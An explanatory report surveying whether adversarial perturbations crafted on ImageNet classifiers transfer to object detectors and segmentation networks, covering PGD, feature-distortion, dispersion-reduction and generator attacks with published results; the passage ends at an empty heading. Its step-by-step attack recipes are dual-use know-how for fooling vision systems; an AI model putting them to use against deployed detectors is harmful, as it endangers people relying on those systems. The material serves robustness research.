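# Do adversarial perturbations made on ImageNet classifiers fool object detectors because they share a pretrained backbone?

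## What does a detector take over from an ImageNet classifier?

An object detector is a neural network that returns a box and a label for each object in a photograph. To build most well-known detectors, researchers took an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, replaced its last layers, and trained the network further on photographs with boxes drawn on them. Segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, usually start from such a classifier too.

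An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that is too slight for people to see but makes a classifier give the wrong label. Because a detector contains a large part of a classifier, a perturbation made on the classifier alone might also fool the detector. An attacker could then prepare it from public ImageNet weights, without access to the detector. Even where this works, the inherited part may not be the reason, because two networks that share no weights may still have learned from the same images.

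### From classifier to detector

An ImageNet classifier, trained on about a million labelled images, assigns an image to one of 1,000 classes. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) gives the full layer table of one such network, Darknet-53. The network takes a 256 by 256 pixel image and passes it through convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the previous layer's output. These layers halve the resolution five times while the number of filters grows from 32 to 1,024. They produce a feature map, which is an 8 by 8 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position. The network then averages each of those numbers over the grid, a final layer turns the averages into 1,000 scores, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

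A detector doesn't use the classifier's final averaging and scoring steps, because averaging over the grid discards the positions of objects and the 1,000 scores are for ImageNet's classes. It keeps the layers that produce the feature map, which form the backbone. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) describes the usual division of a detector into a backbone, which is not specific to detection, and the detection-specific modules that follow it, a neck and a head.

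The neck combines feature maps of different resolutions so the detector can handle both small and large objects. In YOLOv3, it enlarges a coarse map by a factor of two and joins it to a finer map from earlier in the network. The head makes predictions from the combined maps. On COCO, a standard detection dataset with 80 classes, YOLOv3's head predicts three boxes at every grid position. Each box needs four numbers for its location and size, one for the likelihood that it contains an object, and 80 class scores, which makes 3 × (4 + 1 + 80) = 255 outputs per position.

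Other detectors arrange the head differently. RetinaNet, the detector in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), has one small network for class scores and another for box coordinates. That paper uses "backbone" more broadly than this report does, to include the neck. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A region proposal network marks places that might hold an object, then a second set of layers labels those places and adjusts the boxes.

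The backbone starts with the classifier's weights, and the new layers start with random ones. In Ren, He and colleagues' *Faster R-CNN* (2015), every new layer of the proposal network gets random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the shared convolutional layers come from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Builders then fine-tune the detector, usually on COCO or the smaller, 20-class PASCAL VOC. The training loss adds up label and box errors, and its gradients flow back through the head and neck into the backbone. The finished detector's backbone is a changed copy of the classifier's, except where the builders froze some layers. Ren and colleagues froze the earliest layers of one of their two backbones to save memory.

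*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) reports that early detectors were trained without pretraining, and that the practice spread after the success of R-CNN, a forerunner of Faster R-CNN. It also found that detectors trained from scratch can often match the accuracy of fine-tuned ones.

Segmentation networks such as DeepLabv3 follow the same plan with a different head, which outputs class scores for every pixel. *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021) lists detection, segmentation and pose estimation as tasks that start from an ImageNet backbone.

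### How an attacker computes a perturbation

For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, the loss L measures how wrong the classifier's output is. Training changes the weights to reduce L, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adds a perturbation δ to the image to increase L. The budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change on the scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 is about 3% of that range. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, by Lu, Jia and colleagues, tests budgets of 8 and 16 and describes the changes at 8 as imperceptible to people who do not have the original for comparison.

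No formula gives the best δ directly, so attackers approach it in small steps. The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

δₜ₊₁ = clip_ε( δₜ + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, evaluated at the current image x + δₜ. It shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step size α. The clip function then keeps each value within ε of the original. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value that always moves the same way reaches its limit after four steps, and the remaining steps can still adjust the perturbation as the gradient changes.

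This kind of attack needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. An attack is white-box when the attacker has full access to the target model, and ordinary detectors have almost no resistance to such attacks. Li and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with these settings on a Faster R-CNN trained normally on PASCAL VOC. The detector's accuracy score fell from 80.4 to 0.1 when the attack targeted the label part of the loss, and to 0.2 when it targeted the box part.

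How well an attack works depends heavily on its settings. A defence called AARD had a published score of 41.5 under a PGD attack whose step size equalled the whole perturbation budget. Li and colleagues reran the attack on the released model, changing only the step size, to a quarter of the budget, and the score fell to 0.7. A weak attack result can therefore mean either that the detector is robust or that the attack was badly tuned, and the same uncertainty applies to transfer experiments.

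In a transfer experiment, the attacker computes a perturbation on one network, the source model, and tests it on another, the target model, without using the target's gradients. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, call the source model a surrogate. They also distinguish black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows nothing about the target's inner workings, from gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge. An attacker who has the ImageNet weights from which a detector was initialized fits the gray-box description better, even without having seen the detector.

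### How researchers score the damage

Detection scores depend on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. A prediction counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU exceeds a threshold. For each class, the evaluator ranks all predicted boxes by confidence and, at each rank, records the share of boxes so far that are correct and the share of true objects found. Average precision summarises this record in one number, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the classes.

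The IoU threshold differs between datasets. PASCAL VOC results, including the Faster R-CNN scores above, use a threshold of 0.5, and this score is often written AP50. COCO's main score averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so boxes must fit objects much more closely to score well. On COCO, the same YOLOv3 predictions get 57.9 on AP50 and 33.0 on the averaged score. A ten-point drop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

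Redmon and Farhadi object that mAP depends only on how detections rank by confidence within each class. A perturbation that fills an image with false boxes therefore hardly lowers mAP if the detector gives them all less confidence than the true ones, although a user would see a badly cluttered image.

The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). It is the overlap between the pixels the network assigned to a class and the pixels that truly belong to it, divided by their union and averaged over classes.

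Some transfer studies perturb ImageNet photographs, most of which have no boxes or pixel labels that fit a COCO detector. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the target model's own predictions on the clean image as the ground truth. The clean image then scores 100 by construction, whatever mistakes the detector makes on it. A score of 20 after perturbation means that the detector's output has changed a great deal, but it is not comparable to an ordinary mAP of 20.

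### Three meanings of a shared backbone

Papers say that a source and a target "share a backbone" in at least three situations.

A detector can start from the same pretrained weights as the classifier used to attack it. Suppose an attacker downloads a ResNet-50 classifier (ResNet is a widely used family of classifiers, and 50 is the number of layers) and uses it to attack a RetinaNet detector whose builders started from the same file. This is realistic, because *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, which introduced RetinaNet, states that its ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones are the ImageNet models that ResNet's creators released. All the difference between the two backbones then comes from fine-tuning.

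A detector can share a classifier's architecture without sharing its weights. Two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting points have identical layers and similar accuracy but different weights. If a filter in one responds to fur, the filter at the same position in the other need not. The detectors YOLOv3 and one version of the later YOLOX both use Darknet-53, but the YOLOX version did not start from ImageNet weights.

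A detector's backbone can share pretraining data with a classifier without sharing its weights. VGG-16, an older classifier with a simpler layout, and ResNet-50 differ in depth and in how their layers connect, so their weights don't correspond, but both are usually trained on the same million ImageNet photographs. Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on VGG-16 and tested them on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. They also used Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 as sources, and their other targets had ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Darknet-53 or MobileNet backbones, so none of the pairs shared a weight file.

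Shared data could matter because of non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network predict correctly on clean images but that a tiny perturbation can flip. An example is a faint texture that accompanies one class. If two networks learn to rely on the same pattern from the same photographs, a perturbation that flips it for one may flip it for the other, even if their layers differ.

The three situations overlap, because two networks that start from the same weight file also have the same architecture and pretraining data. If perturbations made on a ResNet-50 classifier harm a ResNet-50 detector more than perturbations made on VGG-16 do, the gap might come from the shared weights or from the shared architecture. Separating the two requires a second ResNet-50 classifier, trained on the same data from a different random start. If its perturbations harm the detector just as much,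 the shared weights don't explain the gap.

### Which models start from ImageNet weights

The kinds of sharing that are possible depend on the target's history, and detectors have come to differ in this respect.

| Model | Backbone | Where the backbone's weights begin |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (2015) | VGG-16 or the smaller ZF net | ImageNet classification |
| RetinaNet (2017) | ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 | ImageNet classification |
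| YOLOv3 (2018) | Darknet-53 | ImageNet classification |
| DeepLabv3 (segmentation) | ResNet-101 in the version Lu and colleagues attacked | ImageNet classification, the usual start for segmentation networks |
| YOLOX (2021) | Darknet-53 and others | Random weights |
| YOLO26 | Its own design | Detection on Objects365, then COCO |
| Real-time DETR-type detectors | PResNet or PP-HGNetv2 | Four million unlabelled images, then ImageNet |
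| Plain-DETR on DINOv3 (2025) | DINOv3 | Self-supervised training, without labels |

The older entries all start from ImageNet-pretrained weights. For example, the YOLOv3 project page, *YOLO*, gives the same file of Darknet-53 weights as the starting point for training on PASCAL VOC and on COCO. In *YOLOX*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) added two strong forms of data augmentation, which paste training images together or blend them. They found that ImageNet pretraining then brought no further benefit, so they trained all their later models from scratch.

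YOLO26, a recent YOLO model, was pretrained on the detection dataset Objects365, which Ultralytics says has about 2 million images and 30 million boxes. Ultralytics' *YOLO26 Training Recipe* describes 150 epochs on Objects365 followed by fine-tuning on COCO, and lists no ImageNet stage. All the published COCO versions therefore started from pretrained weights, but an ImageNet classifier is not the natural source of perturbations for attacking them.

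DETR-type detectors use a transformer to predict the whole set of boxes at once. *Le-DETR* (2026) points out that their real-time versions mostly use backbones pretrained on four million unlabelled images before ImageNet. In the wider field, pretraining on ImageNet alone is still more common and takes less compute. *DINOv3* (2025) departs further from ImageNet pretraining by attaching a detector of 100 million parameters to a frozen, self-supervised backbone. Anyone with the DINOv3 weights therefore has that detector's exact backbone, whereas ImageNet weights match the backbone of a fine-tuned detector less closely.

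Lu and colleagues list COCO as the "pretrained dataset" of their YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN targets. This label is easy to misread, because it refers to the finished detectors they downloaded and does not identify the weights from which those backbones were trained.

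## How can a perturbation made on a classifier disturb a detector?

When a detector is built from a classifier, a perturbation that changes the classifier's feature map may change the detector's feature map in a similar way. Whether the detector then gives wrong boxes or labels depends on how fine-tuning changed the backbone and on which features the head uses.

### Following a perturbation through both networks

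We can write the classifier as g(b(x)), where x is the image, b is the backbone and g is the last layers. We can write the detector as h(b′(x)), where b′ is b after fine-tuning and h is the neck and head.

When an attacker adds a small perturbation δ, each feature changes by roughly the sum of the pixel changes, each multiplied by the feature's gradient with respect to that pixel value. These gradients form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. If J is the Jacobian of b at x, and J′ is that of b′, then

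b(x + δ) − b(x) ≈ Jδ

b′(x + δ) − b′(x) ≈ J′δ = Jδ + (J′ − J)δ

The detector's feature shift is the classifier's shift, Jδ, plus a fine-tuning term, (J′ − J)δ, which reflects how fine-tuning changed the backbone's gradients. The attacker can compute Jδ from the public weights, but not the fine-tuning term. If the detector's builders froze the whole backbone, that term is zero and the features shift by the same amount in both networks.

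The head turns the shift into a change of about HJ′δ in the detector's outputs, where H is the Jacobian of h. Transfer is therefore likely when the fine-tuning term is small compared with Jδ and the outputs depend strongly on the features that Jδ moves. A large fine-tuning term can point in the same direction as Jδ and enlarge the shift, so it doesn't always protect the detector.

These equations are first-order approximations that use gradients at the clean image, so they may be inaccurate at x + δ when the budget is 16. The division into two terms still holds, because the equations become exact if J and J′ are the average Jacobians along the straight line from x to x + δ.

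*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) applies the chain rule to a similar problem, in which the targets are networks fine-tuned from SAM, a public segmentation model. The attacker computes the gradient on the public model, and it differs from the fine-tuned model's gradient. The paper proposes adding noise to the gradient during the attack, so that the perturbation depends less on the public model's exact gradients.

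The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the backbone has only two features, one for fur texture and one for body outline.

| | Fur texture | Body outline |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's features on the clean image | 6 | 2 |
| Classifier's shift, Jδ | −4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning term, (J′ − J)δ | +1 | +0.4 |
| Detector's features on the perturbed image | 3 | 2.4 |

Suppose the detector reports a dog when its score, the fur feature minus 4, is positive. The perturbation lowers the score from 2 to −1, so the detector misses the dog. A detector with the same backbone whose score was the outline feature minus 1 would still find the dog, because its score would rise from 1 to 1.4. The fur-based detector would also have found the dog if fine-tuning had changed the gradients more. With a fine-tuning term of +3 for fur, the fur feature would have fallen only to 5, giving a score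 of 1.

### Why fooling the classifier may not be enough

The PGD attack described earlier increases the classification loss, so its gradient reaches the backbone only through g. The attack moves features in directions that change the class scores, but those directions may matter little to a detector. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds as separate classes, while COCO has one class for all dogs. A perturbation that changes the predicted breed fools the classifier, but the features may still clearly indicate a dog.

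Where the features change also matters. The classifier averages each feature over the grid, so an attack on its label only has to change the average, and it can do this partly by changing features in the background. The features over the object, which the detector's head needs to locate it, may then change little.

*FDA* (2019) used feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from its deep features, to compare how attacks affect those features. After a PGD attack on the label, the deep features still held high-level information about the clean image. The paper's own attack corrupts the features at every layer and removes much of that information. It also disrupted image captioning and style transfer, two tasks that use a classifier's features, where earlier attacks failed or had weaker effects. Neither task is object detection, but both show that changing a classifier's label is different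 from damaging its features.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, found a related pattern between two classifiers. They ran an iterative label attack on Inception-v3 and tested the images on Inception-v4. With more steps, the attack distorted the source model's features less, and the target model's accuracy recovered. A variant with momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, kept the distortion high and transferred better. This shows only a correlation between feature distortion and transfer, since momentum also changes other things about the search.

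*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) also compares classifiers. It reports that perturbations of the classification layer are too specific to the source model, while the best transfer attacks disturb features throughout the source and target networks.

Lu and colleagues used several label attacks as baselines, and these also cut detection scores sharply, especially when run for 100 steps instead of 20.

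### Pushing features away from their clean values

A feature-space attack distorts the features directly instead of using the classification loss. It doesn't need the image's correct label or use the classifier's last layers.

Naseer and colleagues call their version neural representation distortion. If F(x) is the feature map of the clean image at a chosen layer, and x′ is the perturbed image, the attack solves

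maximise ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖², with every pixel value of x′ within ε of x

The double bars mean that the attacker squares the change in each feature and adds up the results. The layer is conv3.3 of VGG-16, the third convolutional layer in the network's third group and the seventh of 13 overall. The attack has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Run VGG-16 up to conv3.3 and compute the squared difference from the clean features.
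3. Compute the gradient of that difference with respect to the image, and update the image by x′ ← x′ + ε · sign(gradient).
4. Clip every pixel value to within ε of the original, then return to step 2, for up to 100 rounds.

The noise is necessary because the squared difference is at its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction for the first update. Each update moves pixel values by the whole budget, whereas the PGD attack described earlier moved them by a quarter of it. Using several layers at once took much more computation and did not notably improve the attack.

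Naseer and colleagues justify the method by the common practice of building detectors on ImageNet backbones. However, their source was VGG-16 and their detector was RetinaNet, whose standard backbones are ResNets. Without shared weights, the features of the two networks don't correspond one to one, so J′ − J is meaningless. The derivation then needs a matrix M that expresses the detector's features as combinations of the classifier's:

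J′δ = MJδ + (J′ − MJ)δ

A perturbation is likely to transfer if some M makes the last term small, which happens when two networks have learned similar features but arranged them differently. If a perturbation made on VGG-16 fools a ResNet detector, that is therefore evidence that the two networks learned similar features, not that the detector inherited the classifier's weights.

The backbone attack is designed for the case where the weights do match. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the exact pretrained backbone from which the target's builders started. The attack maximises the cosine distance between the clean and perturbed features at the backbone's output:

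maximise 1 − cos(b(x′), b(x))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features are proportional and falls as their proportions diverge. The attack starts from uniform random noise within the budget, then repeats the PGD update with the cosine distance as the loss. It treats the clean features as constants and keeps every pixel value within the valid range. Arakelyan and colleagues tested it on fine-tuned classifiers, not object detectors, and their backbones were pretrained with self-supervised learning instead of ImageNet classification.

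### Flattening the feature map

Dispersion reduction makes a feature map more uniform instead of pushing it away from its clean values. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, compare it to lowering an image's contrast until the objects in it are hard to make out. The attack solves

minimise σ(F(x′)), with every pixel value of x′ within ε of x

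where σ is the standard deviation over all the numbers in the feature map.

A feature map with only four values, (1, 1, 1, 5), has a mean of 2 and deviations from the mean of (−1, −1, −1, 3). The squared deviations add up to 12, so the standard deviation, using n − 1 = 3, is √(12/3) = 2. Halving each deviation gives (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1. The strong response is now weaker and the weak ones are stronger, so the pattern stands out less.

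The gradient of σ with respect to feature aᵢ is (aᵢ − ā) / ((n − 1)σ), where ā is the mean. For the four features it is (−1/6, −1/6, −1/6, 1/2), and subtracting three times this gradient halves every deviation from the mean. The attacker can't edit features directly, so in each round they backpropagate the gradient to the pixels, change the image and clip the perturbation to the budget. They don't need to add random noise at the start, because the gradient of σ at the clean image is normally nonzero.

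Jia and colleagues used Adam for the updates, an optimiser that adapts each step's size to recent gradients. Lu and colleagues also used Adam against Google's image recognition services, but for public detectors they ran 100 steps with a step size of 4 and a budget of 16. They used layer conv3.3 in VGG-16, the end of the first main group of blocks (group A) in Inception-v3, and layer conv3.8.3 in ResNet-152.

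### Does a flatter feature map lower the scores?

Lu and colleagues argue that flattening must reduce any score that was high on the clean image. They consider a score that is a weighted sum of the features, y = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ. A step of size α against the gradient of σ changes it by

Δy = −α · Cov(w, a) / σ(a)

where Cov(w, a) is the covariance of the weights and the features. It is positive when the larger weights tend to fall on the larger features. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of 2√(n − 1), which doesn't affect the sign.) The argument is that a high score means the weights are aligned with the features, so the covariance is positive and the score falls. Nothing in this depends on the task, so the score could belong to a class, a box or any useful intermediate feature.

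The step from a high score to a positive covariance doesn't always hold. The four features from before, with their deviations halved, give these scores:

| Weights | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | 3.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 8 |
| (2, 2, 2, 1) | 11 | 12.5 |

The highest of the three scores rises because its smallest weight applies to the largest feature. A sum can be large just because all the weights and features are positive, while covariance depends only on how they vary around their means. The argument therefore works for a filter that responds to a distinctive pattern, but not for one that responds to overall activity.

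A lower score also doesn't guarantee a wrong label. If two classes' weights add up to the same total and neither class has a constant offset, halving every deviation halves the gap between their scores, and the higher class stays ahead. A detector can be more vulnerable because it usually discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold, so a uniform drop in scores could remove objects without changing the order of the classes.

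The formula is also limited because it is linear. VGG-16 has six more convolutional layers after conv3.3, each followed by a step that sets negative values to zero. The formula describes the next layer's outputs before that step, but not the full path to a class score or a box. It also assumes that the features move exactly against the gradient of σ, but pixel changes can move them only in directions that the backbone's Jacobian allows, and flattening one part of the map may alter another.

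This argument explains why many useful responses in the source model should weaken, but not why the perturbation should transfer to another model. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that it transfers because vision networks have similar low-level features, and they support this with experiments on other models.

### How the three attacks differ

Each feature-space loss favours different changes. The table again starts from the features (1, 1, 1, 5), where the squared difference and cosine distance are 0 and the standard deviation is 2.

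| Features after the change | Squared difference | Standard deviation | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations halved: (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5) | 3 | 1 | 0.05 |
| All features doubled: (2, 2, 2, 10) | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Large value moved: (5, 1, 1, 1) | 32 | 2 | 0.57 |

Neural representation distortion maximises the squared difference, so it favours doubling the features or moving the large value. Doubling does not help the backbone attack because it leaves the proportions of the features unchanged. Only flattening the features helps dispersion reduction.

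If the four numbers are one feature's values at four grid positions, the changes could cause different detection errors. Moving the large value might make the detector put a box in the wrong place, while flattening the values might make it miss the object. A large loss doesn't ensure that the head uses the features that changed. All three attacks have this weakness, though to a lesser degree than a label attack.

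### Why middle layers work best

The derivation applies at any depth. An attacker can cut the backbone at a middle layer, compute the feature shift there, and treat all the detector's later layers as part of h. The best layer is one where the budget allows a large shift, the two networks have similar features, and the later layers don't suppress the change.

The budget is the main limit in the earliest layers. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so its output can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In later layers, many small changes can add up. When Lu and colleagues attacked different layers of VGG-16, attacks on the middle layers reduced the standard deviation most and did the most damage to detectors and segmentation networks. They suggest that the budget prevents a large reduction in the early layers, while the late layers start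 with a small standard deviation.

In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) found that an attack on late features worked well on the source model but transferred poorly. They also generated images that strongly activate individual filters in several networks. Early filters responded to colours and edges, middle ones to textures, and late ones to whole objects. The textures looked alike across architectures and tasks, while the late filters were more specific to the task.

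Nakka and Salzmann also measured how similar layers are with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares how two layers arrange the same set of images and is 1 when the arrangements match. A middle layer of VGG-16 and one of DenseNet-121 scored 0.79, while the last layers they compared scored 0.45, which fits their explanation. However, two early layers from the same pair of networks scored 0.71, and for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 some pairs of early and late layers scored about as high as the middle ones. Similarity can explain why VGG-16's last layers are a poor choice, but the limited budget better explains why the early ones are. All these scores compare ImageNet classifiers with each other, not with detectors.

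Targeting a middle layer does not always work best against detectors. Jia and colleagues applied dispersion reduction to an early, a middle and a late layer of two source models and measured the mAP of two detectors, where a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

| Source layer | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, early (conv1.2) | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| VGG-16, middle (conv3.3) | 18.3 | 33.8 |
| VGG-16, late (conv5.1) | 34.0 | 41.5 |
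| ResNet-152, early (conv1) | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152, middle (conv3.8.3) | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152, late (conv5.3.3) | 20.5 | 38.5 |

The middle layer was clearly best against both detectors when VGG-16 was the source, but the late layer was best against both when the source was ResNet-152. Jia and colleagues still chose the middle layer of ResNet-152, which did the most damage to the two classifiers they tested.

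"Middle" also covers a range of depths. Of the four groups of blocks in ResNet-152, Lu and colleagues attacked the end of the second, while Nakka and Salzmann got the best results from the third. The best depth can also depend on how much the target's images differ from ImageNet's. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used ResNet-152 to attack classifiers for other datasets. Their best layer was early for small, low-resolution images, in the middle for classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, and late for other ImageNet classifiers. They conclude that low-level features are more similar across kinds of images than high-level features are.

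### Training a network to make the perturbations

The attacks described so far run a new search for every image. A generator is a network that learns to produce perturbations, after which each image needs only one pass through it. Nakka and Salzmann train theirs against a pretrained classifier whose weights stay fixed:

1. Pass a clean image x through the classifier and record its features at a middle layer.
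2. Pass x through the generator, and clip the result to within ε of x to get the perturbed image x̂.
3. Pass x̂ through the classifier and record its features at the same layer.
4. Use Adam to change the generator's weights so that ‖F(x̂) − F(x)‖² increases, then continue with more images.

This is the squared difference used in neural representation distortion, but the updates change the generator's weights instead of the pixels of one image. The training needs no labels and doesn't have to use ImageNet photographs. Nakka and Salzmann also trained generators on comics, paintings and chest X-rays. Generators trained on paintings fooled ImageNet classifiers more often than those trained on X-rays, and the classifier's features for paintings were also closer to its features for ImageNet photographs.

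Nakka and Salzmann compared the generator with a direct PGD search that used the same loss and a budget of 10. On classifiers other than the source, the search changed the predicted label for 41.8% of images, and the generator changed it for 86.8%. Part of this gap may come from running the search for only 10 steps. Naseer and colleagues ran theirs for up to 100 steps and found that it kept getting stronger.

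Among Nakka and Salzmann's ImageNet-trained generators, those trained against ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 transferred to other classifiers better than the one trained against VGG-16. Naseer and colleagues had recommended VGG-16 as the source model, reporting that Inception and ResNet networks did not allow enough feature distortion for their attack. That limitation probably came from their search method, not the networks' features.

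Zhang and colleagues train a similar generator, but minimise the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features at a middle layer. They add two optional changes to make it work on unfamiliar images. Random normalisation shifts and rescales the pixel values of the training images by random amounts, so the generator trains on a wider range of brightness and contrast. The attention variant averages the feature map over its channels (each channel is the grid of values from one filter), then multiplies every channel by this average, so positions with a strong overall response count for more in the loss.

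With VGG-16 as the source and a budget of 10, the basic generator cut the average accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers from 90.9% to 51.1%. Random normalisation lowered it to 43.2%, and attention lowered it to 40.7%. Combining the two did not always help, and it was less effective with DenseNet-169 as the source. These targets are all classifiers, but Nakka and Salzmann tested their generators on SSD, a one-stage detector, with four different backbones.

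A generator can reach a high feature loss by disturbing only a few features. *NAT* (2025) found that a generator trained with Nakka and Salzmann's loss mainly disrupted a small set of channels related to one concept and left most of the others nearly unchanged. The loss adds up squared changes, so a change of 10 in one channel counts as much as a change of 1 in each of 100 channels. *NAT* instead trains generators to disrupt individual channels. When a perturbation disrupts only a few channels, the damage to a detector depends on whether its backbone has counterparts of those channels and whether its head relies on them.

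## Do perturbations made on classifiers fool detectors and segmentation networks at all?

They can, although an early test found no effect. Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, made perturbations on the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They ran perturbed images through two detectors with ResNet-50 backbones, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and through Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. Mask R-CNN outlines each object as well as drawing a box around it. All three networks had the same backbone architecture as one of the classifiers, but their boxes and outlines looked the same with and without the perturbation.

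Gurbaxani and Mishra's evidence was one pair of example images for detection and one for Mask R-CNN. They named IoU as their measure but gave no scores for these models. A detector can lose a third of its mAP and still find a dog in a particular photograph, so they could have missed a large effect.

### Does cropping explain the failure?

Gurbaxani and Mishra blamed cropping, reasoning that a detector crops out each object before passing it to a classifier, and that cropping destroys the perturbation. They had seen cropping do this in a test on a classifier, which labelled a perturbed photograph of a Labrador "tennis ball" with 76% confidence. Removing one row of pixels lowered the confidence to 50%, and after slightly more cropping the label was a retriever again.

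None of the three targets crops the image in this way. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN run the backbone once on the whole image and crop regions from the feature map, which the perturbation has already changed. RetinaNet crops nothing, because its head makes predictions at every position of the feature map. If cropping protected detectors, RetinaNet should have been fooled, but its output didn't visibly change either.

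Resizing is a more plausible cause. In the same study, enlarging the perturbed photograph also brought back the label "Labrador retriever". Detectors usually rescale an image before the backbone processes it. The original Faster R-CNN scales the shorter side to 600 pixels, which would enlarge a 224-pixel image about 2.7 times and stretch the perturbation with it.

The attacks were also unlikely to transfer. A perturbation made on ResNet-50 failed even on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Two of the three attacks, the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, were targeted, so they pushed the image towards one chosen wrong class. Naseer and colleagues note that untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, transfer better. The third attack, DeepFool, was untargeted, but it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the source model's label, which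 leaves little margin for fooling a different network.

The size of the FGSM perturbation is also unclear, because Gurbaxani and Mishra give it as 0.3 without a pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation is very large, equal to about 77 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. If they run from 0 to 255, it would be rounded away when the image was saved with whole-number pixel values.

### Detectors that lost most of their accuracy

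In the same year, Naseer and colleagues measured large drops in accuracy with their feature-space attack on VGG-16. They tested RetinaNet on the 40,500 images of the COCO validation set and scored it against the true boxes at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They also tried to remove the perturbation by processing the images first.

| Processing before RetinaNet | Clean mAP | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
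| None | 53.8 | 22.8 | 5.2 |
| Heavy JPEG compression (quality 20) | 40.0 | 19.1 | 4.6 |
| Median filter | 43.5 | 19.6 | 5.1 |
| Strong total variation smoothing | 42.8 | 32.2 | 9.6 |

At a budget of 16, RetinaNet lost about 90% of its score. JPEG compression and median filtering gave almost no protection, but smoothing helped considerably at a budget of 8. The results show that a perturbation made on a classifier can be less fragile than the ones Gurbaxani and Mishra tested, although none of these operations is a crop or a rotation.

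Naseer and colleagues also attacked SegNet-Basic, a segmentation network, on 233 street scenes. The share of pixels it labelled correctly fell from 79.7% to 52.5% at a perturbation budget of 8 and to 32.6% at 16. They did not test random noise of the same size, so part of each drop may be damage that any change of that size would cause.

*Cross-Task Attack* (Zeng, Gong and Jiang, 2024) did include random noise. Its own attack uses attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a network's output. It averages the maps of a ResNet-50 classifier, an SSD detector and a U-Net segmentation network, then inverts the result to mark areas that contribute little to any of the three outputs. A generator learns to make perturbations that move ResNet-50's attention to those areas. This is not purely a classifier attack, because it also uses a detector and a segmentation network.

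The comparison attacks include two that use only a classification loss. One randomly alters the image's frequencies at each step, and the other adds further random transformations. Zeng and colleagues tested all the attacks on ImageNet classifiers and, for the other tasks, on PASCAL VOC. These are the scores at a budget of 16:

| Images | VGG-19 (accuracy) | YOLOv3 (mAP) | Faster R-CNN (mAP) | DeepLabv3 (mIoU) | FCN (mIoU) |
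|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.9 | 59.4 | 51.2 | 76.3 | 70.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.7 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 71.2 | 64.2 |
| Dispersion reduction | 46.2 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 59.1 | 50.0 |
| Label attack, frequency changes only | 0.7 | 33.1 | 26.7 | 50.2 | 38.5 |
| Label attack, all transformations | 0.7 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Cross-task attention attack | 7.5 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 32.1 | 22.7 |

Noise lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 6.5 points, while the stronger label attack lowered it by 32.3. The classification loss alone can therefore produce perturbations that harm a detector far more than this noise.

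The table also shows that an attack's success against classifiers is a poor predictor of its damage to detectors. The label attack with frequency changes removed almost all of VGG-19's accuracy but only about half of Faster R-CNN's score. Dispersion reduction removed 37% of VGG-19's accuracy and 40% of Faster R-CNN's score. This fits the argument that a label attack can change the predicted class without disturbing the features that a detector needs.

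### What do the results from 2025 and 2026 add?

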